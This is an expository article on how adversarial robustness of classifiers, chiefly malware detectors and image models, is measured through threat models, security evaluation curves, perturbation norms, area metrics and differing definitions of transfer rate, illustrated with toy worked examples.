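# Measuring adversarial robustness with security evaluation curves, transfer rates and perturbation norms

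## Classifiers under attack and what an evaluation has to state

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving right answers when someone alters its inputs on purpose. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as harmless files and malware. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date the first work to 2004, when researchers began to show that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. By 2013 two groups had independently found a general method for fooling classifiers that also worked on neural networks. One of them found that changes to an image could be so slight that people barely noticed them.

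An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes such changes at test time, after the classifier has been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training.

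### A malware detector

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), Huang, Verma and colleagues at the security company McAfee attacked a proprietary malware detector that judges programs by their API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to write a file, open a window and so on. The detector turns a log of these calls into a list of 491 numbers, called features, with one for each type of call, and scales each to lie between 0 and 1. A four-layer neural network then converts the features into a degree of confidence that the program is malware.

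The mechanics are easier to see in a much smaller detector. Suppose it checks for only four API calls, records a 1 for each call the program makes and a 0 for each it doesn't, and adds up the weights of the calls it finds. The calls named below are real, but the weights are invented.

| API call | Weight | Original malware | After two added calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| writeprocessmemory | +3 | 1 | 1 |
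| winexec | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| destroyicon | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| waitmessage | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 5 | 1.5 |

The detector flags any program that scores 2.5 or more. This cut-off is the decision threshold, and the inputs that score exactly 2.5 form the decision boundary. The detector flags the original malware, which scores 5, but misses the altered version, which scores 1.5 even though it still makes both suspicious calls. In a neural network, the boundary curves in complicated ways through 491 dimensions, but an evasion attack still moves an input across it.

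Two rates describe how a detector performs before anyone attacks it. The detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Huang and colleagues report that their undefended detector had a detection rate of 0.883 and passed 0.964 of the harmless files, so its false positive rate was 0.036.

The threshold affects both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1 in the toy detector would catch the altered malware, but it would also flag every harmless program that scores between 1 and 2.5. A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate under any attack and is useless, so a detection rate under attack means little without the false positive rate. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a ranking of machine-learning detectors for Windows malware, generally sets each detector's threshold so that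 it wrongly flags 1% of harmless files.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that even at the same false positive rate, models have different thresholds and so detect different sets of malware before any attack. It therefore attacks only the files that every model in the comparison detects. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves mostly easy, confidently detected malware in the test.

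The choice of files also changes the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files, and an attack hides 45 of those 90. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* divides by the detected files and would report 50%. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by all the files submitted, which gives 45% if the ten files the detector already missed do not count as successes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares attacks on image classifiers, counts inputs that the model already gets wrong as successes at distance zero, so its formula gives 55%.

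### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual way to judge a classifier is to train it on part of the collected data and measure how often it is right on the rest, which gives its clean accuracy. Using clean accuracy to estimate future performance assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as the data already collected. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), whose framework first appeared in a journal in 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli argue that an attacker breaks this assumption. Malware authors who learn what a detector looks for will write programs that differ from last year's in whatever way helps them most. The distribution shifts because of the classifier, and the shift cannot be predicted from the old data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested eight spam filters of nearly equal quality and found that they deteriorated at very different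 rates under attack.

Adding random noise to the test set does not fix this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker searches for the fault instead of sampling at random. For example, adding API calls at random did not lower the malware detector's detection rate, but adding calls that the attack had picked for their effect on the verdict lowered it sharply.

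A security evaluation has to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified whatever an attacker does within stated limits. When measured on malware alone, this is the detection rate under attack. Evaluators usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly, because that would mean checking every permitted change to every input. Instead, they run the best attacks they have and count the inputs that are still correctly classified. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors.

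### Goal, knowledge and capability

An evaluation that allows an attacker to do anything within stated limits has to specify those limits. Biggio and colleagues specify them with a three-part model of the attacker. They assume the attacker acts rationally, so once an evaluator has fixed the three parts, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem.

An evaluation first has to state the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to pass malicious inputs off as legitimate, block legitimate users, or extract private information from the system. The attack may target one particular input or as many as possible. For malware the goal is usually simple. Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs flagged as malicious.

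The attacker's knowledge can cover up to five things: the training data, the feature set, the type of learning algorithm, the trained parameters (the weights, in the toy detector), and the classifier's feedback on inputs the attacker chooses.

Capability is what the attacker can change. Biggio and colleagues ask whether the attacker reaches the training data or only the test data, whether the attack alters the proportions of malicious and legitimate inputs, which inputs the attacker controls, and which features of those inputs can change and by how much. The last item affects the measurements most directly. Huang and colleagues let their attack add API calls but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working. In the toy detector, deleting writeprocessmemory would lower the score to 2 and evade detection with one change, but the program may need that call to do its damage. With additions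 only, the attacker needs two changes. Whether the detector withstands a budget of one change therefore depends on whether deletions are allowed, which an evaluator could easily leave unstated.

Malware classifiers add a complication that images mostly do not have. An attacker can set a pixel directly, but can change a malware feature only by writing a program that produces it. Vassilev and colleagues list this step from altered features back to a working file as a known difficulty of attacks in cybersecurity. An attack that stops at the features may produce feature values that no program could have.

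Carlini and colleagues give a more basic reason for stating all three parts, which together make up the threat model. A claim of robustness should be possible to refute. Without a threat model, the claim that a detector is robust is either impossible to test or trivially false, because an attacker without limits can always win. The threat model also limits what critics can count as a break. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack that needs a larger distance has not broken it, though the finding may still be useful.

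### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most papers reduce the attacker's knowledge to one of three labels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but the setting approximates the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but in many versions can query it by submitting inputs and seeing the verdicts, sometimes with confidence scores. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between.

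The grey-box category is so broad that two results on malware can rest on nearly opposite assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who knows the features but not the model or the training data, while *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) assumes one who has the training data. The black-box label is also imprecise. Biggio and Roli object that every attacker starts with some knowledge, because an attacker has to know roughly what a detector examines before any change can affect it. Inserting code that never runs, for example, does nothing against a detector that monitors how programs behave.

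An attacker without access to the target model can build a surrogate model (some papers write "substitute"), construct adversarial examples on it, and then try to fool the target with them. An example transfers if it also fools the target. Huang and colleagues trained a five-layer network as a surrogate for the four-layer target. It learned from 57,170 samples, which is also the size of the training set they describe as a subset of the target's training samples. Their attacker therefore seems to have had more than the paper's grey-box definition allows, and their transfer results may somewhat favour the attack.

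Carlini and colleagues say that a defence has to hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, so an evaluator should assume the attacker has that knowledge. Cryptographers have followed the same rule since the nineteenth century. The defender may still keep a secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

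In practice this requires more than a standard white-box attack. Such attacks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the features move the score fastest. Some defences distort the gradient but barely move the decision boundary, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples are as close as before. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for instance by estimating the gradient from queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that circumvented 13 published defences with such attacks.

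### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and four norms

Cinà and colleagues divide attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack tries to cause the worst error it can within a set limit on the size of the change, usually written ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Against the toy detector, a fixed-budget attack limited to one added call chooses destroyicon and lowers the score to 3, but fails. A minimum-norm attack finds that two added calls are needed, so the evaluator also knows that an attack can't succeed with a smaller budget and can with a larger one.

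Researchers disagree about which family suits a security test. Biggio and Roli argue that an evaluation should push inputs deep into the wrong class, because a real attacker would use the full perturbation budget to do so. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole evaluation on minimum-norm attacks, because they trace robustness across all budgets, whereas a common benchmark checks only one. The choice matters more for transfer than for a white-box attack on a single model. In the white-box case, a perfect attack of either family will find an error if some change within ε causes one. In transfer, an example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary can easily fail to cross the target's. Real attacks are imperfect, so the distance that a minimum-norm attack finds is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance.

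Which perturbation is smallest depends on how one measures size, and most work uses one of four Lp norms. For example, an attack might change four features by (0.3, 0, 0.4, 0).

- L0 counts the features that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

In one of Huang and colleagues' settings, the attack may alter 2.5% of the 491 features, or 12, by 0.1 each. If all 12 rise by the full 0.1, the change measures 12 in L0, 1.2 in L1, about 0.35 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.1 could change all 491 features by that amount, while one with an L0 limit of 12 could change 12 features as far as their ranges allow. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model which resists small changes spread over the whole input may be much weaker against a few large ones,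 so a robustness figure holds only for the norm in which the evaluator measured it. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for features that are either present or absent. They add that for malware the change may not need to be small, since the altered program only has to keep its harmful behaviour and escape detection.

Huang and colleagues evaluated their attack with three measurements. The security evaluation curve plots the detection rate against attack strength, which shows how quickly a detector fails as the attacker is allowed to change more. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on a surrogate that also fool the target, although papers differ on the denominator. It shows how well an attack works without access to the target model. The L2 distance between each adversarial example and its original measures how far the attack had to move the input.

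## Mathematical results on the security evaluation curve

### From distances to a curve

A security evaluation curve is a running count of distances. For any input x, let d\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get x wrong, in whatever norm the evaluation uses. An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change, so its distance is 0. Scionis and colleagues define the ideal curve as the share of inputs whose smallest fooling change exceeds ε:

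ρ\*(ε) = (number of inputs with d\*(x) > ε) / (total number of inputs)

Suppose ten inputs have smallest fooling distances of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6.

| Budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs with d\* > ε | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| ρ\*(ε) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The true curve never rises, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change. A measured curve can rise if the evaluator runs a separate attack at each budget and one of the attacks performs poorly, or if the evaluator tests changes of exactly ε instead of at most ε. The evaluator can fix this by counting an input as misclassified at every budget above the smallest one that fooled the classifier.

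At ε = 0 the curve equals clean accuracy, which is 0.9 here because only one input is misclassified without any perturbation. The curve falls to one half at the median distance. In the example it stays at 0.5 from ε = 2 until just before 3, so any value in that range is a median, and the usual convention picks the midpoint, 2.5. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports this median for classifiers of handwritten digits. The median requires no choice of ε, and a few extreme distances barely affect it.

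The area under the curve is the mean smallest distance. To see why, give each of the ten inputs a horizontal strip of height 0.1 that runs from 0 to its distance. At any ε, the strips that reach past ε have a combined height of exactly ρ\*(ε), so the stacked strips fill the area under the curve. Their total area is 0.1 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 6) = 3.0. Adding up the steps of the curve gives the same number: 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.0. In general, for N inputs:

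∫ ρ\*(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ d\*(x)

The integral runs from 0 to infinity, and inputs that the classifier already gets wrong enter the mean as zeros.

Evaluators often have only a few points on the curve and join them with straight lines. In the example, this would give an area of 2.55 instead of 3.0, because the true curve is a staircase and the straight lines cut off its corners. The error shrinks as the tested budgets get closer together. When the budget is a count, such as the number of added API calls, adding up the steps gives the exact area.

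A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve, or a binary search over budgets for each input. Carlini and colleagues describe building the curve from a minimum-norm attack by sorting the adversarial examples by distance, then sweeping a threshold along the sorted list. They recommend extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero.

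An attack may never succeed on some inputs. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives such inputs an infinite distance, as Schott and colleagues do. The median distance is then infinite if the attack fails on more than half of the inputs, and the mean is infinite if it fails on even one. The area under the curve therefore has to be computed up to some largest budget, unless the attack eventually succeeds on every input.

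### Why real attacks give only an upper bound

The distance d(x) that an attack finds for an input is an upper bound on d\*(x). Replacing d\*(x) with d(x) in the formula gives the measured curve ρ(ε), which lies on or above ρ\*(ε) at every budget.

Suppose the attack finds the smallest change for nine of the ten inputs, but for the other, which is at distance 1, it finds only a change of size 4. The measured curve is then 0.8 at ε = 1, 0.6 at ε = 2 and 0.5 at ε = 3, each 0.1 too high, and the area grows from 3.0 to 3.3. Such errors always raise the curve, so testing more inputs does not average them out. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each input, which lowers the bound.

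Attacks alone cannot prove that one classifier is more robust than another. Suppose classifier A has a measured robust accuracy of 0.6 and classifier B has 0.5, both at the same ε. If the attack worked badly on A, the true figures could still be 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. To prove that A is more robust, an evaluator needs a lower bound on A's robust accuracy that exceeds the upper bound on B's, and attacks cannot supply lower bounds.

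In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to find the smallest change that fools a network on each image. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no change within ε fools the network on a given input or finds one that does. They repeated this at different values of ε to narrow down the smallest distance. This worked for 12 small networks that classify handwritten digits, but for many networks that classify photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) or German traffic signs, it took too much computation to yield dependable distributions of these distances.

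The limits are still tight for L0 attacks, in which the attacker picks a few pixels and changes them to any value. *FocusBranch* (2026), which tried budgets of up to six pixels, verified 99.8% of its candidate cases with a budget of three pixels and 86.6% with five. The time limit was half an hour per case for all but the largest network. For most classifiers, then, verification can establish only a short stretch of the true curve near ε = 0, if any, and the rest has to be estimated from attacks.

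### Clean accuracy and distance in one number

Because misclassified inputs enter the mean as zeros, the area is a product:

area = clean accuracy × mean distance of the correctly classified inputs

In the example, the area is 0.9 × 3.33 = 3.0. A classifier that gets only 60% of its inputs right, but with a mean distance of 5 for those, has the same area. Anyone who expects mostly ordinary inputs would still choose the classifier with 90% accuracy.

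The same mixture occurs at every budget. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) computes the attack success rate over the inputs classified correctly before the attack, and notes that accuracy under attack depends on both this rate and clean accuracy. At ε = 2 in the example, the attack succeeds on four of the nine correctly classified inputs, so accuracy under attack is 0.9 × (1 − 4/9) = 0.5, which matches the curve.

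In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed a second curve, the margin curve, which gives the share of inputs for which some change of size at most ε alters the classifier's output, whether or not the original output was correct. It starts at zero for every classifier and depends only on how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary.

One of their examples shows why it helps to have both curves. It uses an artificial data set in which the first feature agrees with the label with probability p and each of many other features is weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that uses only the first feature has accuracy p and keeps it for every L∞ budget below 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is more accurate on unaltered data but loses most of that accuracy at a small budget, so the two accuracy curves cross. The margin curves show that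 the difference at ε = 0 comes from ordinary errors, and the difference at larger budgets comes from correctly classified points that lie close to the decision boundary.

### Curves that change places

When two curves cross, the ranking of the models depends on the perturbation budget. This happened in an early comparison by Schott and colleagues between their own digit classifiers and an adversarially trained network, whose training data included attacked inputs. The adversarially trained network came out ahead at an L∞ budget of 0.3, but one of their own models would have done so at 0.35.

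Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, turned this into a general argument. They plot the error 1 − ρ\*(ε) instead of the accuracy, so their curves rise where the accuracy curves here fall. Their opening example has two classifiers that both separate a toy data set perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and one with a squiggly boundary. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary. Half the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary, and the other half lie more than 2ε from it. The squiggly classifier's robust accuracy therefore drops from 1 at a budget of ε to 0 at 2ε, while the smooth classifier's is 0.5 at both, so which one ranks as more robust depends on the budget.

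They then prove that this can happen as often as one likes. Take any two finite sets of positive budgets with no member in common. There is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers, both with perfect clean accuracy, such that one classifier is strictly more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. (The paper's main text states this for arbitrary disjoint sets, but the proof covers finite ones.)

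The construction needs only points on a line and two decision boundaries. The printed proof has errors in its labels and indices, but a small example shows the idea. Let the two sets of budgets be {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Place three inputs of class 0 at −4.5, −6.5 and −6.5, and four inputs of class 1 at 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5. Classifier A has its boundary at −4 and classifier B has its boundary at +4, so both classify all seven inputs correctly. An attacker with a budget of at most 4 can push only the class 0 inputs across A's boundary, which are 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 away from it. The same attacker can push only the class 1 inputs across B's boundary, which are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 away.

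| Budget ε | A: inputs still correct | B: inputs still correct | More robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | B |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | A |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | B |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | A |

An evaluator who tested only budgets 1 and 3 would conclude that B is more robust, and adding more points to the example can produce the same error on a finer grid of budgets. The theorem shows that such curves can exist, but not how often the curves of real classifiers cross.

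The measurements by Bosman and colleagues suggest that crossings should be common. For 11 of their 12 digit-classification networks, a statistical test was consistent with log-normal distances, meaning that the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. If that held exactly, the mean and spread of the logarithms would determine a network's whole curve over the inputs it classifies correctly. Two such curves with different spreads always cross exactly once, though the crossing hardly matters if both accuracies are practically 0 or 1 there. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit the log-normal pattern, so the argument applies only to conventionally trained networks.

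Risse and colleagues also looked for crossings among five CIFAR-10 networks released by other researchers, all with the same small architecture of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The table gives robust accuracies, converted from the errors they list.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
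| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Robust loss | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Margin regularisation for L∞ and L1 together | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, where only the standard network does worse. The robust loss, a training objective designed to make robustness provable, rises from third place to first.

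These networks are now of historical interest only, and the table supports only limited conclusions. Adversarial training falls from 0.62 to 0.08 while the robust loss falls from 0.57 to 0.27, a difference far too large to be noise on a test set of 10,000 images. The last change of order, 0.09 against 0.08, could be mostly rounding. All the figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds. Each row is a single trained network, which limits what one can conclude about the training method. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that provable robustness at a fixed budget varies widely between networks that differ only in their training seed. The general point that the order of defences can change has held up better than this ranking, since Scionis and colleagues found many such changes among much newer defences in 2026.

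Testing at a single budget can also distort how people build defences. Risse and colleagues noticed that, for two image datasets, the curves of margin-regularised networks bend at about ε = 0.1, the budget targeted in training. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundaries just beyond the distance used in the test. A full curve makes the bend visible, though it doesn't prevent this kind of training. Few papers at the time would have revealed such a bend. Of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget and just five examined a wide range.

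### What a change of norm does to the curve

A linear classifier compares a score, which is a weighted sum of features, with a threshold. If m is the gap between an input's score and the threshold, and w is the vector of weights, the smallest Lp distance from the input to the boundary is m divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm is L1 for L∞ distance, L2 for L2 distance and L∞ for L1 distance. This formula follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits how far a change of a given size can move the score.

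The toy malware detector has weights 3, 2, −2 and −1.5, and the original malware scores 2.5 above the threshold. If an attacker could change its four features freely, the distances to the boundary would be:

- L∞: 2.5 / (3 + 2 + 2 + 1.5) = 0.29
- L2: 2.5 / √(9 + 4 + 4 + 2.25) = 0.57
- L1: 2.5 / 3 = 0.83

The weights are the same for every input, so the ratio between these distances is also the same. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis. Risse and colleagues extended the result to all Lp norms with p ≥ 1.

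The result assumes that the attacker can change any feature by any amount, which is rarely true of malware. Suppose the attacker can only increase features, up to a maximum of 1. The original malware is then 1.0 from the boundary in L2 and 1.33 in L1. A program that makes only the writeprocessmemory call scores 3 and is 0.2 from the boundary in L2 and 0.25 in L1. The ratio of L1 to L2 distance is 1.33 for the first program and 1.25 for the second, so the L1 and L2 curves no longer have the same shape, even though the detector is linear.

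Each linear classifier also has its own stretching factor, so the robustness ranking of two classifiers can depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues give a graphical example, and two inputs are enough to reproduce the effect. Classifier A uses one feature, and the inputs lie 1.2 and 3 away from its boundary in L∞. Classifier B weights two features equally, and the same inputs lie 1 and 2 away from its boundary. In L∞, A is at least as robust as B at every budget. In L2, A's distances are still 1.2 and 3, but B's grow by a factor of √2 to 1.41 and 2.83. B is therefore more robust at a budget of 1.3, while A is more robust at 2.9.

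Curved boundaries allow larger differences between norms. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, all at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it but at varying L1 and L∞ distances. The L2 curve drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, while the L1 and L∞ curves fall in several steps.

A perturbation's L∞ norm is never larger than its L2 norm, which is never larger than its L1 norm. At any given ε, an L∞ attacker can therefore make every change available to an L2 or L1 attacker, so for every classifier the L∞ accuracy curve is the lowest of the three. Göpfert and colleagues infer that robustness in L∞ is enough to establish robustness in the other norms. This is correct at equal ε, but the resulting guarantee is weak for images. Robustness to L∞ changes of 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, whereas moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10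 image by 8/255 is an L2 change of 1.74.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A curve drawn only on malware leaves out false positives, the harmless files that a detector flags. For a linear detector, lowering the threshold by t increases every detected file's distance from the boundary by t divided by the partner norm of the weights. In an example where the ten inputs are malicious files, the threshold drops enough to add 1 to the distance of each of the nine detected files, while the tenth scores so low that the detector still misses it. The detection rate at ε = 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the area under the curve from 3.0 to 3.9. The detector's weights are unchanged, and it now flags more harmless files.

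At the extreme, a useless detector that flags everything has a perfectly flat curve at 1. A similar result holds for classifiers in general under randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the underlying model picks most often. The more consistent the model's answers, the larger the certified radius, which is the L2 distance within which the smoothed answer provably cannot change. Many papers rank such defences by their average radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. This average is again the area under a curve, but the distances are now lower bounds instead of upper bounds. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input can reach an arbitrarily high average, given enough noisy samples.

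With several classes, an evaluator can detect such a classifier from its clean accuracy. In malware detection, the evaluator needs the false positive rate, measured on a separate set of harmless files. An evaluator should therefore set each detector's threshold so that all detectors wrongly flag the same share of the same harmless files, say 1%, before drawing the curves. The curves may still start at different heights, which reflects a real difference between the detectors, since one catches more malware than the other at the same false positive rate.

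The detection rate under attack depends on both ε and the false positive rate, and a security evaluation curve shows how it varies with ε at one fixed false positive rate. The ranking of two detectors may therefore change with the chosen rate, with detector A ahead at 1% and detector B ahead at 0.1%, and it may also change with ε. Measuring very low false positive rates requires many harmless files, since 0.1% of 1,000 files is a single file.

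### What an area gains and loses

An area reduces the curve to one number without singling out a budget. The idea has several versions. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, use one called AURAC, the area under the robust accuracy curve, to compare defences for a type of neural network that sees each training example only once. They measure accuracy at seven L∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, join the points with straight lines and divide the area by the width of the interval:

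AURAC = 1/(0.35 − 0.05) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, for ε from 0.05 to 0.35

The result is the average robust accuracy over that range of budgets. Cairns and colleagues calculate it on 1,000 test images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. They report clean accuracy separately and give the product of the two in an appendix.

On USPS, a collection of handwritten digits, the area and a single budget disagree about which of two defences is better.

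| Defence | Accuracy at ε = 0.30 | AURAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online adversarial training | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Two-stage selective training | 5.4% | 28.2% |

Both gaps are larger than the variation over three training runs. Online adversarial training, which learns from fresh attacks as each example arrives, classifies about twice as many images correctly under a strong attack. Two-stage selective training starts with weak attacks, moves on to stronger ones and learns only from those that succeed. It has the higher average, so it must do better at smaller budgets. Multiplying by clean accuracy doesn't change either ranking. The area is the wrong measure here for an operator who expects attacks of strength 0.30.

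The area under the curve no longer equals the mean distance when it is computed over a limited range. Over the range from 0.05 to 0.35, the area leaves out the first 0.05 of each input's distance and anything beyond 0.35. An image that an attacker can get misclassified with a change of 0.36 therefore counts as much as one that needs a change of 0.9. This keeps a few very large distances from dominating the average, but the result depends on the chosen end points.

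There is a case for ending the curve before accuracy reaches zero. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest images from different classes. For CIFAR-10 the smallest L∞ distance they found is 0.27, which they take as roughly the point where robustness and accuracy conflict. The conflict begins at half that distance, because an image midway between the two is within reach of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. For the traffic signs the smallest distance is 0.07, so the conflict begins at 0.035, barely above the common test budget of 8/255. At first this affects only the closest pairs, but at large budgets a classifier increasingly gains area under the curve by ignoring differences that matter. Extending the axis until accuracy reaches zero, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, is still a good check on the attack.

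The area can also be limited by accuracy. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, argue that nobody will use a classifier whose accuracy is below some minimum, so any robustness it has beyond that point is worthless. They therefore count the area only up to the budget at which accuracy drops below the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the ten-input example scores 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1 instead of 3.0. The researchers compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network scored best for minimums above about 95%, and the network trained against the weakest attacks scored best for minimums between 85% and 95%. Lower minimums favoured networks trained against stronger attacks. The evaluator must choose a minimum accuracy instead of a budget, but the minimum may be easier to justify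 from the consequences of errors in an application.

More seriously, the average radius can rise while results on many inputs get worse. In randomised smoothing, the radius grows very quickly as the model's consistency on an input approaches 100%. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising consistency from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. Training methods that raise the average therefore tend to concentrate on easy inputs. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, plain training with noise gave an average radius of 0.562 and an accuracy of 68.7% on unaltered images. A method they designed to exploit this weakness, partly by discarding hard images during training, raised the average to 0.760 but lowered accuracy to 59.3%. They found seven papers that had claimed the best results to date based on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius. They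 recommend abandoning the average and reporting accuracy at each radius.

Comparing areas under the curve is less misleading when the classifier stays the same. The attack optimality index, which Cinà and colleagues introduced in *AttackBench* and Scionis and colleagues build on, uses these areas to compare attacks on a single model. Clean accuracy is then the same for every attack, so a smaller area means that the attack found smaller perturbations on average.

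If one classifier's curve lies above another's at every budget, it has the larger area over any range and under any weighting of budgets, and its median is at least as large. If the curves cross, some weightings favour one classifier and some favour the other, so their ranking by area depends on the weighting chosen.

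## Definitions of transfer rate and how they change the number

A security evaluation curve usually describes an attack built on the model under test. An attacker without access to that model has to build the attack on a surrogate, and the transfer rate measures how often such an attack also succeeds against the model under test. Papers share this general idea but use different formulas. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, defines the transfer rate as the extent to which an adversarial example designed for one model also causes errors in others, but does not specify a denominator. Papers that specify one differ in their choice, and a single experiment can yield 27% or 45% depending on which denominator is used.

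### Four rates from one experiment

Suppose an evaluator alters 1,000 malicious files to fool a surrogate and then submits them to the target detector. The target missed 100 of the original files and misses 400 of the altered ones. The surrogate misses 800 of the altered files, and the target misses 360 of those 800. Both models had detected the originals of 700 of the 800, and the target now misses 270 of those 700.

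The formulas use three sets. S contains the inputs whose altered version fools the surrogate, T contains the inputs whose altered version the target gets wrong, and C contains the inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack. N is the number of attacked inputs, # denotes the number of inputs in a set, and ∩ denotes the inputs that two sets share.

| Rate | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
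| Overall | #T / N | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| Conditional | #(S ∩ T) / #S | 360 / 800 = 45% |
| Clean conditional | #(C ∩ S ∩ T) / #(C ∩ S) | 270 / 700 = 38.6% |
| Joint | #(C ∩ S ∩ T) / N | 270 / 1,000 = 27% |

The overall rate is one minus the target's accuracy on the altered inputs. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) reports that accuracy as "transfer accuracy". Huang and colleagues' malware study equates the transfer rate with one minus the detection rate.

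*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the conditional rate the "fooling rate" and describes it as the most popular metric for transfer. However, its list of terms defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, which is the overall rate. In the example, the two definitions give 45% and 40% respectively.

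Li and colleagues call the clean conditional rate the "transfer rate" and report it next to transfer accuracy. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), also uses this rate. The joint rate comes from *TRS* (2021), which presents a method for training a group of models that do not share the same weaknesses.

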